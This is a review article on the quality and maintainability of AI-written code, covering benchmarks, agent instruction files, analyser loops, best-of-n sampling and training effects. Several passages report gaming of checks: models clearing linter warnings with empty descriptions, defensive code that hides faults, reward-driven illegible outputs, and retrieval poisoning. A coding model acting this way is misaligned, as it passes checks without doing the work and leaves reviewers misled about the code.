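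Those models were also fairly old, and included GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder. As a check, the researchers gave 600 of their tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Analysers still reported defects in its code for about two-thirds of the tasks. But the researchers had picked tasks on which code tends to have problems, so this isn't the model's defect rate in ordinary work.

Santa Molison and colleagues tried three ways of getting solutions from GPT-4o to compare with human code. In one of them, the prompt included human solutions to the same problem, so the resulting code isn't independent of the human code in the comparison.

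Xu and colleagues' results also differ by language, so a result for Python may not hold for other languages. The researchers suggest that models are more used to solving algorithmic problems in C and C++ than in Python, but they did not test this explanation. Security findings also differed by language in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*. Models produced more of them than people did in Python and Java, but in C the human code had more of the severe ones.

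The choice of measure can reverse a result for the same programs. In Xu and colleagues' Python sample, every model's code had more branches than the human code, which suggests that the models' code was harder to maintain. But the human code ranked second from last on the Maintainability Index.

### Changes to real projects

Changes to an existing project are a better test of structure, because the programmer has to decide where new code belongs. *SWE-CI* compares such changes, and the 20 models that scored lower than people on the Maintainability Index also changed fewer lines on the tasks they solved.

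Those two results seem to conflict, since the index usually favours shorter code. *SWE-CI* suggests that people used their extra lines to restructure the code, for example by moving shared logic into its own module, which changes many lines but can leave each file simpler. Models made the smallest change that met the requirement.

But the researchers had told the programming agent to make only necessary changes and not to "over-develop", and they gave it at most five requirements per round. The human developers worked under no such rule, and some of their changes may have had nothing to do with the tests. The result therefore shows how agents work when told to change little, an instruction many teams do give, but it does not show that the models are unable to reorganise code. Running the same tasks without that instruction would help show whether the instruction or a lack of ability explains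 the result.

Data from whole repositories are consistent with the *SWE-CI* results, although they are weaker evidence about the cause. Kadam cites a study that compared GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a coding tool built around language models, with projects that did not, measuring how both groups changed over the same period. The adopters produced code faster for a while, but they also had a lasting rise in analyser warnings and code complexity. Kadam also cites figures from the company GitClear, which found that the share of copied code was growing and the share of code that programmers had moved or reorganised was shrinking. Kadam treats GitClear's data as weaker evidence than research with a published method.

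### When agents extend their own code

Coding agents increasingly build on code that they or other agents wrote. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects code quality. It contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new requirement and the program it has written so far, but not its earlier reasoning or the tests.

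In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first version handles only Python. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searching by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that scatters rules about Python through its first version, instead of keeping each language's rules in one place, will have to rewrite much of it at the second stage.

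Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates of other code or that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions:

weight of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = total weight of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ total weight of all functions

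Suppose a program has one function of 36 lines with a complexity of 12, and two functions of 16 lines, each with a complexity of 3. The large function has a weight of 12 × √36 = 72, and the small ones have a weight of 3 × √16 = 12 each. A new feature needs four more conditions, which the agent can put in either of two places.

| Program | Calculation | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 72 ÷ (72 + 12 + 12) | 0.75 |
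| Conditions added to the large function, now 49 lines with a complexity of 16 | 112 ÷ (112 + 12 + 12) | 0.82 |
| Conditions placed in a new function of 16 lines with a complexity of 5 | 72 ÷ (72 + 12 + 12 + 20) | 0.62 |

Agents usually did the equivalent of the second row. Erosion rose during 77% of runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its complexity increased sevenfold. By the end, the function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a programmer would normally write the logic once and call it seven times.

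For a human baseline, Orlanski and colleagues sampled 13,667 changes from the histories of 473 open-source Python repositories.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

Agent code was 2.3 times as verbose as human code and twice as eroded. Human code also declines, but less often and more slowly. Only 18 of the 473 human repositories were more verbose than the average agent program.

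There are two reasons to treat the exact ratios with caution. Orlanski and colleagues drew up their list of wasteful patterns partly from agents' code and from complaints on social media, so it may miss the ways people waste lines. But this can't explain the growth in verbosity, because duplication grew by 96% over the course of a problem while matches to the listed patterns hardly became more frequent. The agents also wrote small new tools, while many of the repositories were large and mature. But hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, had an average erosion of 0.33, almost the same as the whole sample.

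The comparison of how fast erosion grew is less reliable. Erosion grew five times as fast per stage in agents' programs as between sampled changes in the human repositories. But a stage always adds a feature, while a sampled change might be a one-line fix, and any number of other changes might lie between two samples.

The erosion score also has a sharp cut-off, so splitting the function with a complexity of 12 into two halves with a complexity of 6 each would reduce the example program's erosion to zero, even if the halves made no sense separately. Like the older formulas, the score is not affected by names.

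The gap with human code came partly from the basic prompt, which asked the agents only to solve the problem. When Orlanski and colleagues added a list of wasteful habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The share of stages at which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With the extra instructions, agents started from cleaner code, but in most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage.

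### Did code get worse as models got better at making it work?

In an online discussion from when Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3 were among the best coding models, a programmer complained that newer models wrote code that almost always worked but was unpleasant to read. The programmer said that the original GPT-4 had written clear code with bugs in it, while its successors checked their inputs repeatedly and handled situations that could never occur. The programmer blamed training that rewards code for running correctly the first time, because it penalizes bugs heavily and hardly penalizes needless checks.

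In that style, the library function might look like this:

```python
def late_fine_cents(days_late):
    """Return the fine, in cents, for a book returned late."""
    if days_late is None:
        return 0
    if days_late < 0:
        days_late = 0
    chargeable_days = max(days_late - GRACE_DAYS, 0)
    if chargeable_days == 0:
        return 0
    return min(chargeable_days * CENTS_PER_DAY, MAX_FINE_CENTS)
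```

This version passes all the tests and has good names. The second and third checks have no effect, because the last two calculations already give the right answer in those cases. But if a record is missing the number of days, the original function stops with an error that somebody will notice, while the first check makes this version charge nothing and report no error. Defensive code can therefore hide faults as well as lengthen a review.

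If the complaint were generally true, newer and more capable models should write worse code. We can check this within three families of models using Orlanski and colleagues' results for the basic prompt.

| Model | Stages at which all tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
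| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.6% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 0.76 | 0.51 |

In Kimi, a Chinese family of models, the newer version solved more than twice as many stages as the older one but wrote worse code. OpenAI's newer models wrote cleaner code and were also more successful. Claude's code got slightly worse without a clear gain in success. Greater success therefore doesn't always come with worse code, and the differences between companies suggest that training choices matter.

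Kadam's October 2026 comparison of thirteen models is newer and clearer evidence against the complaint. Each model wrote short programs in a single attempt, with no special instructions about quality. Models that solved more of the recent contest problems had fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines (correlation −0.96) and got higher scores from a model judge (correlation 0.90). The pattern also held for larger tasks, where models that did better on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering jobs, had less erosion on *SlopCodeBench* (correlation −0.97).

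Those correlations are less precise than they look. The three closed models solved 67–70% of the contest problems, the seven leading open-weight models 41–62%, and three weaker open models 22–28%. Much of the correlation may come from the gaps between these groups rather than from steady improvement within them. Both of the models Kadam used as judges were among the thirteen tested, so they may have favoured their own output.

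The models also differed less in code quality than in ability. Claude Opus 5.5's code had 21.4 maintainability issues per thousand lines, while code from the weakest model in Kadam's main experiment had 29.2. Kadam compared models with one another, so the results do not show whether the best models now write code as maintainable as people's.

The complaint may still have been right about early 2025 models, which neither comparison includes. One participant in the discussion predicted that code would become much cleaner once training required models to work on their own code over long periods. The improvement since then is consistent with that prediction, but companies also changed many other things about their models.

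### Would maintainers accept the code?

Maintainers deciding whether to accept a change care about all of these qualities and whether the code works. METR estimates that they would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a benchmark's tests. This is still the most direct evidence because it is based on people's decisions.

FrontierCode's scores cover newer models. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the best result in the company's comparison. The share of changes that a maintainer would merge could be higher than 49.1% if version 2.0 still gives partial credit, as the original did.

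Kadam's results suggest that working code rarely loses many points on FrontierCode for its quality. Across the thirteen models compared, this "quality penalty" ranged from 1.25 to 7.59 points. Security was a much bigger problem. On SusVibes, a benchmark of security in real repositories, the share of tasks on which the closed models and the leading open ones passed the functional tests was 38 to 44 percentage points higher than the share on which they passed the security tests.

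A penalty of a few points can be consistent with maintainers refusing half of the changes, because the two figures use different denominators. If a model produces working code for 20% of all tasks and loses 5 points for quality, it has lost a quarter of its working solutions. METR's refusal figure also includes changes that didn't work or broke other code, so poor style accounts for only part of it.

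Agents that maintain a project for a long time often break existing features. In *SWE-CI*, most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had previously passed. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so on more than half. Newer models from the same company always did better overall than older ones, but a maintainer would still have to watch for damage to code the agent was not supposed to affect.

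### Human style is changing too

Human code, which all these comparisons treat as a fixed standard, has been changing as models spread. Xu and colleagues examined just over a million files from 22,074 GitHub repositories that accompany research papers from 2020 to 2025. In Python, the share of function names in snake case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Function names also became longer, and in computer science projects fewer ended in a digit. All of these changes bring the names closer to those that models tend to write. Trends in C and C++ were weaker, and the complexity of the code on GitHub showed no clear trend.

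Xu and colleagues suggest that programmers are picking up the style of model-written code. But some of the trends began before language models were in common use, so models may only have sped them up.

It is also possible that no programmer changed their habits at all. Many of the newer functions are probably the work of models, and a simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that models wrote 30% of the functions in 2025, roughly what Daniotti and colleagues estimated for contributors in the United States at the end of 2024, and that people went on using snake case for 40.7% of theirs. The overall share would still reach 49.8% if models used snake case for 71% of their functions:

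0.7 × 40.7% + 0.3 × 71% = 49.8%

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to follow programmers known not to use models, or at least separate the functions that models probably wrote from the rest.

A drift towards snake case in Python brings code closer to the official style guide, so it is not bad in itself. Xu and colleagues count one-word names such as `train` as "lowercase" rather than snake case, although these also follow the guide. Some of the rise in snake case may therefore come from people and models choosing multi-word names more often, rather than from giving up a rival style such as `maxLength`.

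Code structure may also be eroding. Orlanski and colleagues compared changes from before and after January 2024 in 321 repositories and found that 59% had become more eroded. The typical increase was only 0.014, about half of what an agent's program gained in a single stage. Ageing could explain some of the increase, because erosion tends to rise in human projects anyway.

This drift complicates efforts to make models write like people. If agents wrote many of a project's files, a tool such as Naturalize will learn their habits along with the team's and recommend them to everyone. Future models trained on public code will have the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers can avoid it by using older human code, as Xu and colleagues did with contest solutions from before 2020, but that code also lacks any habits that programmers have since adopted independently of models.

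## Which methods make a model follow conventions without retraining it?

Retraining a model takes data, money and access to its weights, which most teams lack. They can still change the model's input, restrict what it can generate, or revise and choose among its answers afterwards. Suppose the library project from the earlier examples keeps all money in whole cents. If a model writes code that returns a fine as 1.75 dollars, a reviewer would send it back even if the code is tidy and works.

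### Instructions and examples

The simplest method is to put the rule in the prompt, such as "keep money in whole cents". This takes almost no effort, but it becomes less reliable as more rules are added. Kadam reports that when the RACE benchmark combined five requirements, almost every model scored near zero on answers that were both correct and compliant. Models also tended to keep their usual style when an instruction contradicted it. A vague request such as "write maintainable code" doesn't specify which conventions the team wants.

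The prompt can include code in the style the team wants, for the model to imitate. Such examples can convey habits that nobody has put into words. But the model may also imitate accidental features, or copy the surface of an example without following the convention it was meant to show.

In *Show and Tell*, Bohr (2025) compared the two methods over two rounds of work. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a small Python program to read data files, check their columns and save some statistics. It did this 40 times under each of four conditions: no guidance, instructions such as "Write the minimum code that works", two short example functions, and both. In the second round, Bohr asked the model to improve its own program's readability, maintainability and error handling.

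| Guidance | Tokens in first version | Tokens added in revision | Growth | Functions and classes with a description, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,560 | 266 | 10% | 99.6% |
| Examples | 2,036 | 268 | 13% | 99.5% |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 175 | 16% | 37.9% |
| Both | 759 | 126 | 17% | 28.0% |

Instructions cut the length of the first version by more than half, while examples cut it by a fifth. Bohr concludes that instructions keep working as a program grows and examples don't, because programs written from examples alone gained as many tokens in revision as those written without guidance. In percentage terms, though, the instructed programs grew the most. The percentage is a fairer measure than the token count if the revision mostly expanded existing code, but not if it mostly added new error checks, which take about the same space in any program. After revision, the programs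 written with both kinds of guidance were still less than a third as long as the unguided ones.

The experiment shows that a prompt can control style, but not that the resulting programs were easier to read. Nobody read them, and the instructions had told the model to leave out most descriptions. Nearly all the programs passed the test, but it only checked that they produced some output from a five-row file. Bohr used one model and one task. The finding fits what Orlanski and colleagues saw over longer runs, where giving agents a list of bad habits to avoid made their initial code cleaner but did not stop it from getting worse.

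### Instruction files that agents read

A team can write its rules in a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, instead of repeating them in every prompt. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes such a file as a static document that the agent loads at the start of a session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one of the two files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories.

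Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked whether agents follow these files in real projects. They collected 621 versions of the files and 6,541 changes agents made while those versions were in force. A language model picked out the instructions that were clear, concrete and checkable from the code, then wrote a small script to test each one. The scripts can't check some instructions, such as "Run the linter", because following them leaves no trace in the finished files.

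Voria and colleagues could test 2,053 instructions on at least one relevant change. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes it applied to, but they followed most instructions either every time (54.4%) or never (37.3%). Many of these results rest on little evidence, since half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer. But even among instructions that applied to at least five changes, agents followed 86% either always or never.

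When agents seem never to follow an instruction, the script that checks it may be faulty. One of the researchers read 94 scripts and found that 27 did not test the instruction correctly. Most often, the script treated an example from the instruction file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement, so it would fail an agent that had followed the instruction. Other scripts reported success when they found nothing to check. The scripts also checked whole files, so they could count a person's earlier violation against the agent.

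Agents complied more often with instructions about implementation details (64%) than with those about testing (49%), and this gap remained when Voria and colleagues excluded instructions with little evidence. Compliance with instructions about architecture averaged 38%, but that figure comes from only 40 instructions. GitHub Copilot complied more often than Claude Code (66% against 52%), but the two worked on different projects under different rules.

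Real projects can't show how much of this compliance the file caused, because an agent writing Python would probably use snake case anyway. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, avoided this problem by inventing a rule that no agent would follow by chance. Every new or modified function had to begin with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the file, Claude models added the comment to none of 1,669 functions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to 60–68% of functions in the main comparisons.

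McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule from top to bottom and split the guidance across several files, but none of these changes had a detectable effect on compliance. Adding a second file that told the agent never to put such comments inside functions had no detectable effect either. Compliance varied much more with the task. It was 84% when the agent wrote one button, 71% when it built a new dashboard and 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Only the sidebar task consisted mainly of editing existing code, which is most of what maintenance involves, so this result should be tested on more tasks.

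Compliance also fell as a session went on. Each further function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. If an agent starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, then after ten more functions the odds are

4 × 0.944<sup>10</sup> ≈ 2.25 to 1

which is about 69%. The real decline was less regular than this. Much of it came in the first few functions, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline at all. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data, so it needs a separate experiment to confirm it.

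When software can check a rule, a team does better to use that check than to rely on the agent to follow the rule. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a tool called ContextCov that turns the rules in an AGENTS.md file into automatic checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the same rules in the prompt alone.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also cites two ways written rules go wrong. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix. When rules were kept in a separate policy document, agents without a reminder opened it in only 12 of 347 runs.

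*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents generally follow these files and test their work more thoroughly as a result, but don't complete significantly more tasks. That isn't a reason to avoid using the files for conventions, which by definition leave a program's behaviour unchanged.

### Retrieving the project's own code

A retrieval system searches the repository for code related to the task and adds it to the prompt. For a new function about fines, it might find `late_fine_cents`. The model could then call that function instead of writing a new one, and the name would indicate that the project counts in cents. Kadam describes a study of one such system, A3-CodGen. In that study, GPT-3.5 without access to the repository's code reused none of the project's functions and wrote redundant new ones.

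Models that retrieve code usually fail by copying too much of it. On CodeRAG-Bench, a benchmark for retrieval, models copied functions from the retrieved code, sometimes overwriting the function they were supposed to write, and made programs more complicated than necessary. A search can also return old code in a style the team has since abandoned, or code that another agent wrote. Retrieved code is also a security risk. According to Kadam, one study found that a single malicious example in the collection could compromise up to 48% of the generated code.

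### Restricting the output and tidying it afterwards

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of possibilities with probabilities attached. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose a model is about to name the input of a function and gives `a` a probability of 0.5, `d` 0.3 and `days_late` 0.2. A rule against single-letter names removes the first two, so `days_late` becomes certain. (A real name usually takes several tokens, so the software has to keep track of a partly written one.)

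Constrained decoding guarantees that a name has the right form, but not that it is meaningful, since `aa` would also satisfy the rule. Forcing a model away from its most probable wording can also make the code that follows worse. One method in Kadam's review, designed to make code more secure, lowered the share of problems that Llama 3 8B solved from 82% to 72%. Constrained decoding also requires access to the model's internal probabilities. Only 18 of the 628 studies in the review intervene during decoding, and most of those are about security.

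An automatic formatter parses the finished program and prints it again according to fixed rules, so no prompt is likely to handle layout better. But it would leave the one-line function `f` unchanged, because its layout is already fine. The main practical risk is that the first time someone runs a formatter on an old file, it may change hundreds of lines and hide the few that matter to a reviewer.

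### Revising an answer or choosing among several

An analyser loop repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes a program.
2. A static analyser lists the rules that the program breaks.
3. The system sends the model a few of the most serious reports and asks for a revision.
4. It keeps the revision only if the tests still pass and the number of reports has fallen.
5. It stops when the analyser has nothing left to report or the budget runs out.

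Kadam describes a loop of this kind by Blyth and colleagues that ran on GPT-4o's code for ten rounds. The share of programs with security warnings fell from 45% to 13%, and the share that worked rose from 37% to 47%. When this method fails, it is typically because the model's changes pass the analyser but don't satisfy human readers. If a linter reports that `f` has no description, for example, the model can clear the warning by adding an uninformative one, such as "Return the result for a". In one user study, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL, a security analyser.

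In self-critique, the model lists the faults in its own program and then revises it. This requires no other tool and could flag the unexplained 75 in `f`. But the model may miss the same faults in review that it missed while writing, and an open-ended request to improve working code encourages needless changes. When researchers had GPT-4o repeatedly "improve" ten secure programs, critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% over five rounds.

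A second model can review the code, or a second copy of the same model that has not seen the first one's reasoning. The reviewer receives the code with a list of criteria and writes comments, and the first model revises the code, much as in human code review. Elaborate teams of models are expensive, however, and can make code worse. Kadam cites a comparison of six such teams in which some produced code 50–130% more complex than others without solving more problems.

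In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n programs independently. The system discards those that fail the available tests and keeps the highest-scoring one that remains, without revising it. The method can only choose from the programs the model wrote, so if the convention is to return amounts in cents and all n programs return dollars, any program it selects will break the convention.

A method can seem better just because it has more attempts to choose from. If half of a model's programs break a certain rule, four independent attempts will all break it only 1/2<sup>4</sup> of the time, or about 6%. A system that picks the cleanest of four can therefore cut violations from 50% to about 6%, although the model writes exactly as before. Any method that uses four calls to the model should do better than picking the cleanest of four attempts.

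### Kadam's comparison at equal budgets

In the 628 studies that Kadam reviewed, 76% of the evaluations reported a gain in the quality the method targeted, but few gave the competing method the same number of model calls. Kadam therefore ran a controlled comparison, with three runs of every configuration, which cost about $64,000 in model usage fees.

It covers seven methods that need no retraining: a quality instruction, planning the program's structure before coding, retrieval, an analyser loop, self-critique, a reviewer and best-of-n sampling. It also covers some fine-tuned models. The main experiment used Claude Opus 5.5 and three open models (gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4).

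Each method could use 1, 4, 8 or 16 calls, including any for critique or review. Instructions, planning and retrieval need only one call, so the remaining calls generated extra candidates. As in best-of-n sampling, the system dropped candidates that failed the visible tests and chose the one with the lowest weighted count of analyser findings. Any difference from plain best-of-n sampling therefore shows the effect of the instruction, plan or retrieved text.

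| Quality | Tasks | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Readability and maintainability | Parts of RACE and NoFunEval | SonarQube issues, cognitive complexity, two model judges, human ratings |
| Correctness | HumanEval+, LiveCodeBench, programming contests held after July 1, 2026, and DeepSWE | Hidden tests |
| Security | CWEval, BaxBench and PythonSecurityEval | Security tests, simulated attacks and analyser reports |
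| Speed | EvalPerf, EffiBench-X and Mercury | Instructions executed and running time |

The issue count is not an independent measure, because SonarQube takes in reports from Pylint and two security tools that the analyser loop and the ranking also rely on. Kadam gives more weight to the results from the other readability measures, the tests and the attacks because they don't use these tools.

### Claude Opus 5.5, method by method

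These results are for Claude Opus 5.5. Every method except the single attempt could make up to four calls. The judge, also Claude Opus 5.5, scored readability and maintainability from 1 to 5.

| Method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 21.37 | 7.68 | 4.30 |
| Self-critique | 20.45 | 7.54 | 4.31 |
| Quality instruction | 20.01 | 7.53 | 4.42 |
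| Plan first | 18.71 | 7.32 | 4.59 |
| Reviewer | 17.80 | 7.01 | 4.47 |
| Retrieval | 17.32 | 7.66 | 4.52 |
| Best-of-four | 15.32 | 7.26 | 4.73 |
| Analyser loop | 7.81 | 7.75 | 4.53 |

At these rates, a 500-line change would contain about eleven issues when written in a single attempt, ten with the quality instruction, eight with best-of-four and four with the analyser loop.

Best-of-four, with the same prompt as the single attempt, removed 6.05 issues per thousand lines, nearly half of the 13.56 that the loop removed. With the quality instruction added, four candidates and the same ranking removed 1.36 compared with the single attempt, which is within the margin of error of 1.82. That left 4.69 more issues per thousand lines than best-of-four without the instruction.

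With a single call there is nothing to rank, so the results show the effect of the instruction alone. It raised the number of issues per thousand lines by 4.0 to 7.1 on all four models. The programs also became 9–14% longer, but the number of issues grew faster than the number of lines, so length alone does not explain the increase. Complexity and the judges' scores hardly changed. Kadam also cites an earlier study in which asking the model to write as someone who follows best practices for maintainability reduced the number of Pylint issues. The effect of general advice apparently depends on its wording and on the model.

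The analyser loop cut the issue count by almost two-thirds, but the judge scored its code lower than best-of-four's, at 4.53 against 4.73, a gap well outside the margin of 0.08. The loop's code was also slightly more complex. The judge's possible preference for its own writing doesn't explain the gap, because Claude Opus 5.5 wrote both sets of programs. The same judge also ranked the loop below best-of-four on the other three models, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a judge from another company, did so on three of the four models.

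The loop still has advantages. It often stopped early, so it used fewer calls, and it suits teams whose rules forbid merging code with warnings. It did about as well as best-of-n sampling on the security tests and simulated attacks.

Best-of-n sampling usually matched or beat five other methods (instructions, planning, self-critique, the reviewer and retrieval) on the independent measures of readability and security. Across all four models, it did so in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons with each method, though many of these were ties. The exceptions included two models on which the reviewer produced less complex code. On nine further models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, best-of-four sampling again left fewer issues than the other five methods.

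Kadam then ran 66 published techniques, some of which involve retraining, on one of the Gemma models, and 51 did better than a single attempt. Only one was clearly better than best-of-n sampling at its main goal, and chance alone would produce about two such results in 66 comparisons.

### What the human ratings add

Kadam rated 440 of the programs from 1 to 5, and an engineer at the same company rated 383 of them. Neither knew which method or model had produced a program. Every method's average was within 0.19 points of best-of-n sampling, with a margin of error of about 0.26. The analyser loop averaged 0.14 points lower than best-of-n sampling, which is too small a difference to show that people prefer best-of-n sampling. But the ratings give no sign that people noticed the loop's much lower issue counts.

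Over the whole sample, however, programs with fewer issues got higher human ratings (a correlation of −0.81). The two results are compatible because a program generated with few warnings is probably well written in other ways too, whereas removing warnings one by one in a loop doesn't necessarily improve those other qualities. After such a loop, the warning count is no longer a good measure of overall quality.

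The human ratings are the part of the experiment that most needs repeating. Kadam, the study's only author, was one of the two main raters. Three more engineers rated 114 of the programs, but they also worked at Cerby, which paid for the study. The two main raters agreed only moderately, and they might have recognised which method produced a program from its style, such as comments left over from a plan.

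There are other reasons for caution. The readability measures include programs that don't work, and a broken program may look clean because it is short. Kadam matched the number of calls but not the number of tokens, so some methods may have done more computation than others. The same model, Claude Opus 5.5, screened the literature, wrote code, criticised its own code and judged the results.

### From short tasks to a project's unwritten habits

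Kadam's finding about instructions applies to general advice on quality. Every method, including the single attempt, received tasks from RACE and NoFunEval that already state a specific requirement, such as a naming style. The experiment therefore tested whether a general instruction adds anything to a specific one. McMillan tested a specific rule that nothing else favoured, and compliance rose from zero to more than 60%. A team should expect more from "keep money in whole cents" than from "write maintainable code", but should still check the result.

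The experiment also provides little evidence about retrieving a repository's own code. Kadam's retrieval system supplied general advice, in the form of passages from style guides and examples of secure code. Most teams care more about whether a model picks up a project's habits from neighbouring files.

Kadam tried the methods on DeepSWE, a set of long, newly written tasks for 91 repositories, but measured only whether the code worked. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% of the tasks in a single run, 71.9% with best-of-four and 66.2% with the analyser loop. The loop's drop from the single run was larger than the margin of error. For most of the other models, the differences were small. No method measurably changed correctness on the recent contest problems.

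Best-of-n sampling could help with unwritten habits, but it would need a different ranking. Suppose a model counts in cents 30% of the time. The chance that at least one of four programs does so is

1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup> ≈ 76%

A linter has no rule about cents, so ranking by linter reports would leave the chance of choosing a program that uses them at about 30%. A ranking that recognised the use of cents could raise that chance to 76%. Such a ranking might score how predictable each program is from the project's existing code, as Naturalize did, or give a model judge the maintainers' criteria, as FrontierCode does. Kadam found no peer-reviewed method that chooses among candidates by their style or maintainability.

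Somebody also has to notice a habit before an instruction file can include it. Voria and colleagues cite a survey of 300 repositories in which 249 gave agents the commands for running tests, but far fewer included guidance on how to name tests or what to put in them. They also cite a study of mocks, the stand-ins that replace real components during a test. Agents added mocks in 36% of their changes that involved tests, compared with 26% for other contributors. Using mocks more or less often can be reasonable, and an ordinary linter would accept either, so a team may not discover that it has a preference until a reviewer objects.

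## Can training make a model write code that people can read?

Prompts and ranking rules can only work with the programs a model already tends to write. Training changes that tendency, so even a single attempt could be readable. Ordinary training has two main stages, which affect style differently.

### Learning from human code and learning from tests

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text and code, much of it written by people. Training lowers the model's cross-entropy, the measure of prediction error that Hindle and colleagues applied to Java. A model scores better if it assigns a high probability to `max(…, 0)` where programmers usually write it, so it learns conventions that nobody has listed, along with common bad habits.

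In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) reports that systems that turn ordinary language into code all base this reward on functional correctness. In *CodeMidas* (2026), for example, an agent's reward comes from running tests, and no model judges the code.

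CodeMidas uses a common method called GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the library fine task: `late_fine_cents`, the one-line `f`, the version with needless checks, and one that omits the maximum. If passing every test earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average is 0.75. The three working programs each score 0.25 above it, so training encourages them equally. If needless checks make a program even slightly more likely to pass, repeated training could lead the model to add them routinely.

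This might explain the style of today's coding models, but that is conjecture. Kadam cites evidence that GRPO lengthens answers, especially wrong ones, and that rewarding length alone reproduces most of the gains from training on human feedback. But Kadam found no study that measured how either effect changes code quality.

Training a model only to pass tests can badly damage qualities that the tests don't cover, but it doesn't always do so. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model, with tests as the only reward. On database tasks, the share of the 7-billion-parameter version's programs that passed all the tests rose from 65% to 87%, while the share with no detected security flaw fell from 88% to 6%. On general programming problems, the share with no type-checking fault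 barely changed, from 15.8% to 15.0%.

The clearest evidence about readability itself comes from school mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for reaching the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions the model wrote before this training.

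The same thing need not happen to code. In the mathematics experiment, people checked the same text the model used to work out its answers. A coding model can do its untidy working in a separate reasoning step, which may make it easier to keep the finished program readable.

### Cleaning the training data

One remedy is to change the code that a model learns from. Kadam describes how the developers of phi-1, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, had GPT-4 rate the "educational value" of about 100,000 files. They trained a classifier on those ratings, used it to filter code from the web, and added textbooks written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks.

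That score shows that the code worked, not that people could read it more easily. Kadam finds this gap throughout the field, where researchers often select training data for its quality but then measure only whether the model's code is correct. Other researchers refactor the training programs, or remove their code smells, instead of discarding the worst ones. This keeps more of the data, but the model would learn any faults the rewriting introduced. Either way, the model learns what good code looks like in general but not the conventions of a particular library, such as storing money in whole cents.

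Supervised fine-tuning takes less compute than changing pretraining, because it continues training an already pretrained model on a smaller set of good solutions. Yao and colleagues tried it with 2,038 programming tasks. The share of programs with no type-checking fault rose from 16% to 87%, but the share that passed all the tests fell from 59% to 53%.

Copying whole solutions can also be an inefficient way to teach a small distinction. Kadam notes that a secure program and an insecure one often differ in only a few tokens, which have little effect on an average over the whole program. Two security methods, SVEN and SafeCoder, therefore train models only on the parts that changed. The technique would be worth trying on many naming conventions, since two versions of a class may differ only in whether they use the name `res` or `queryResults`.

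### Learning from pairs of programs

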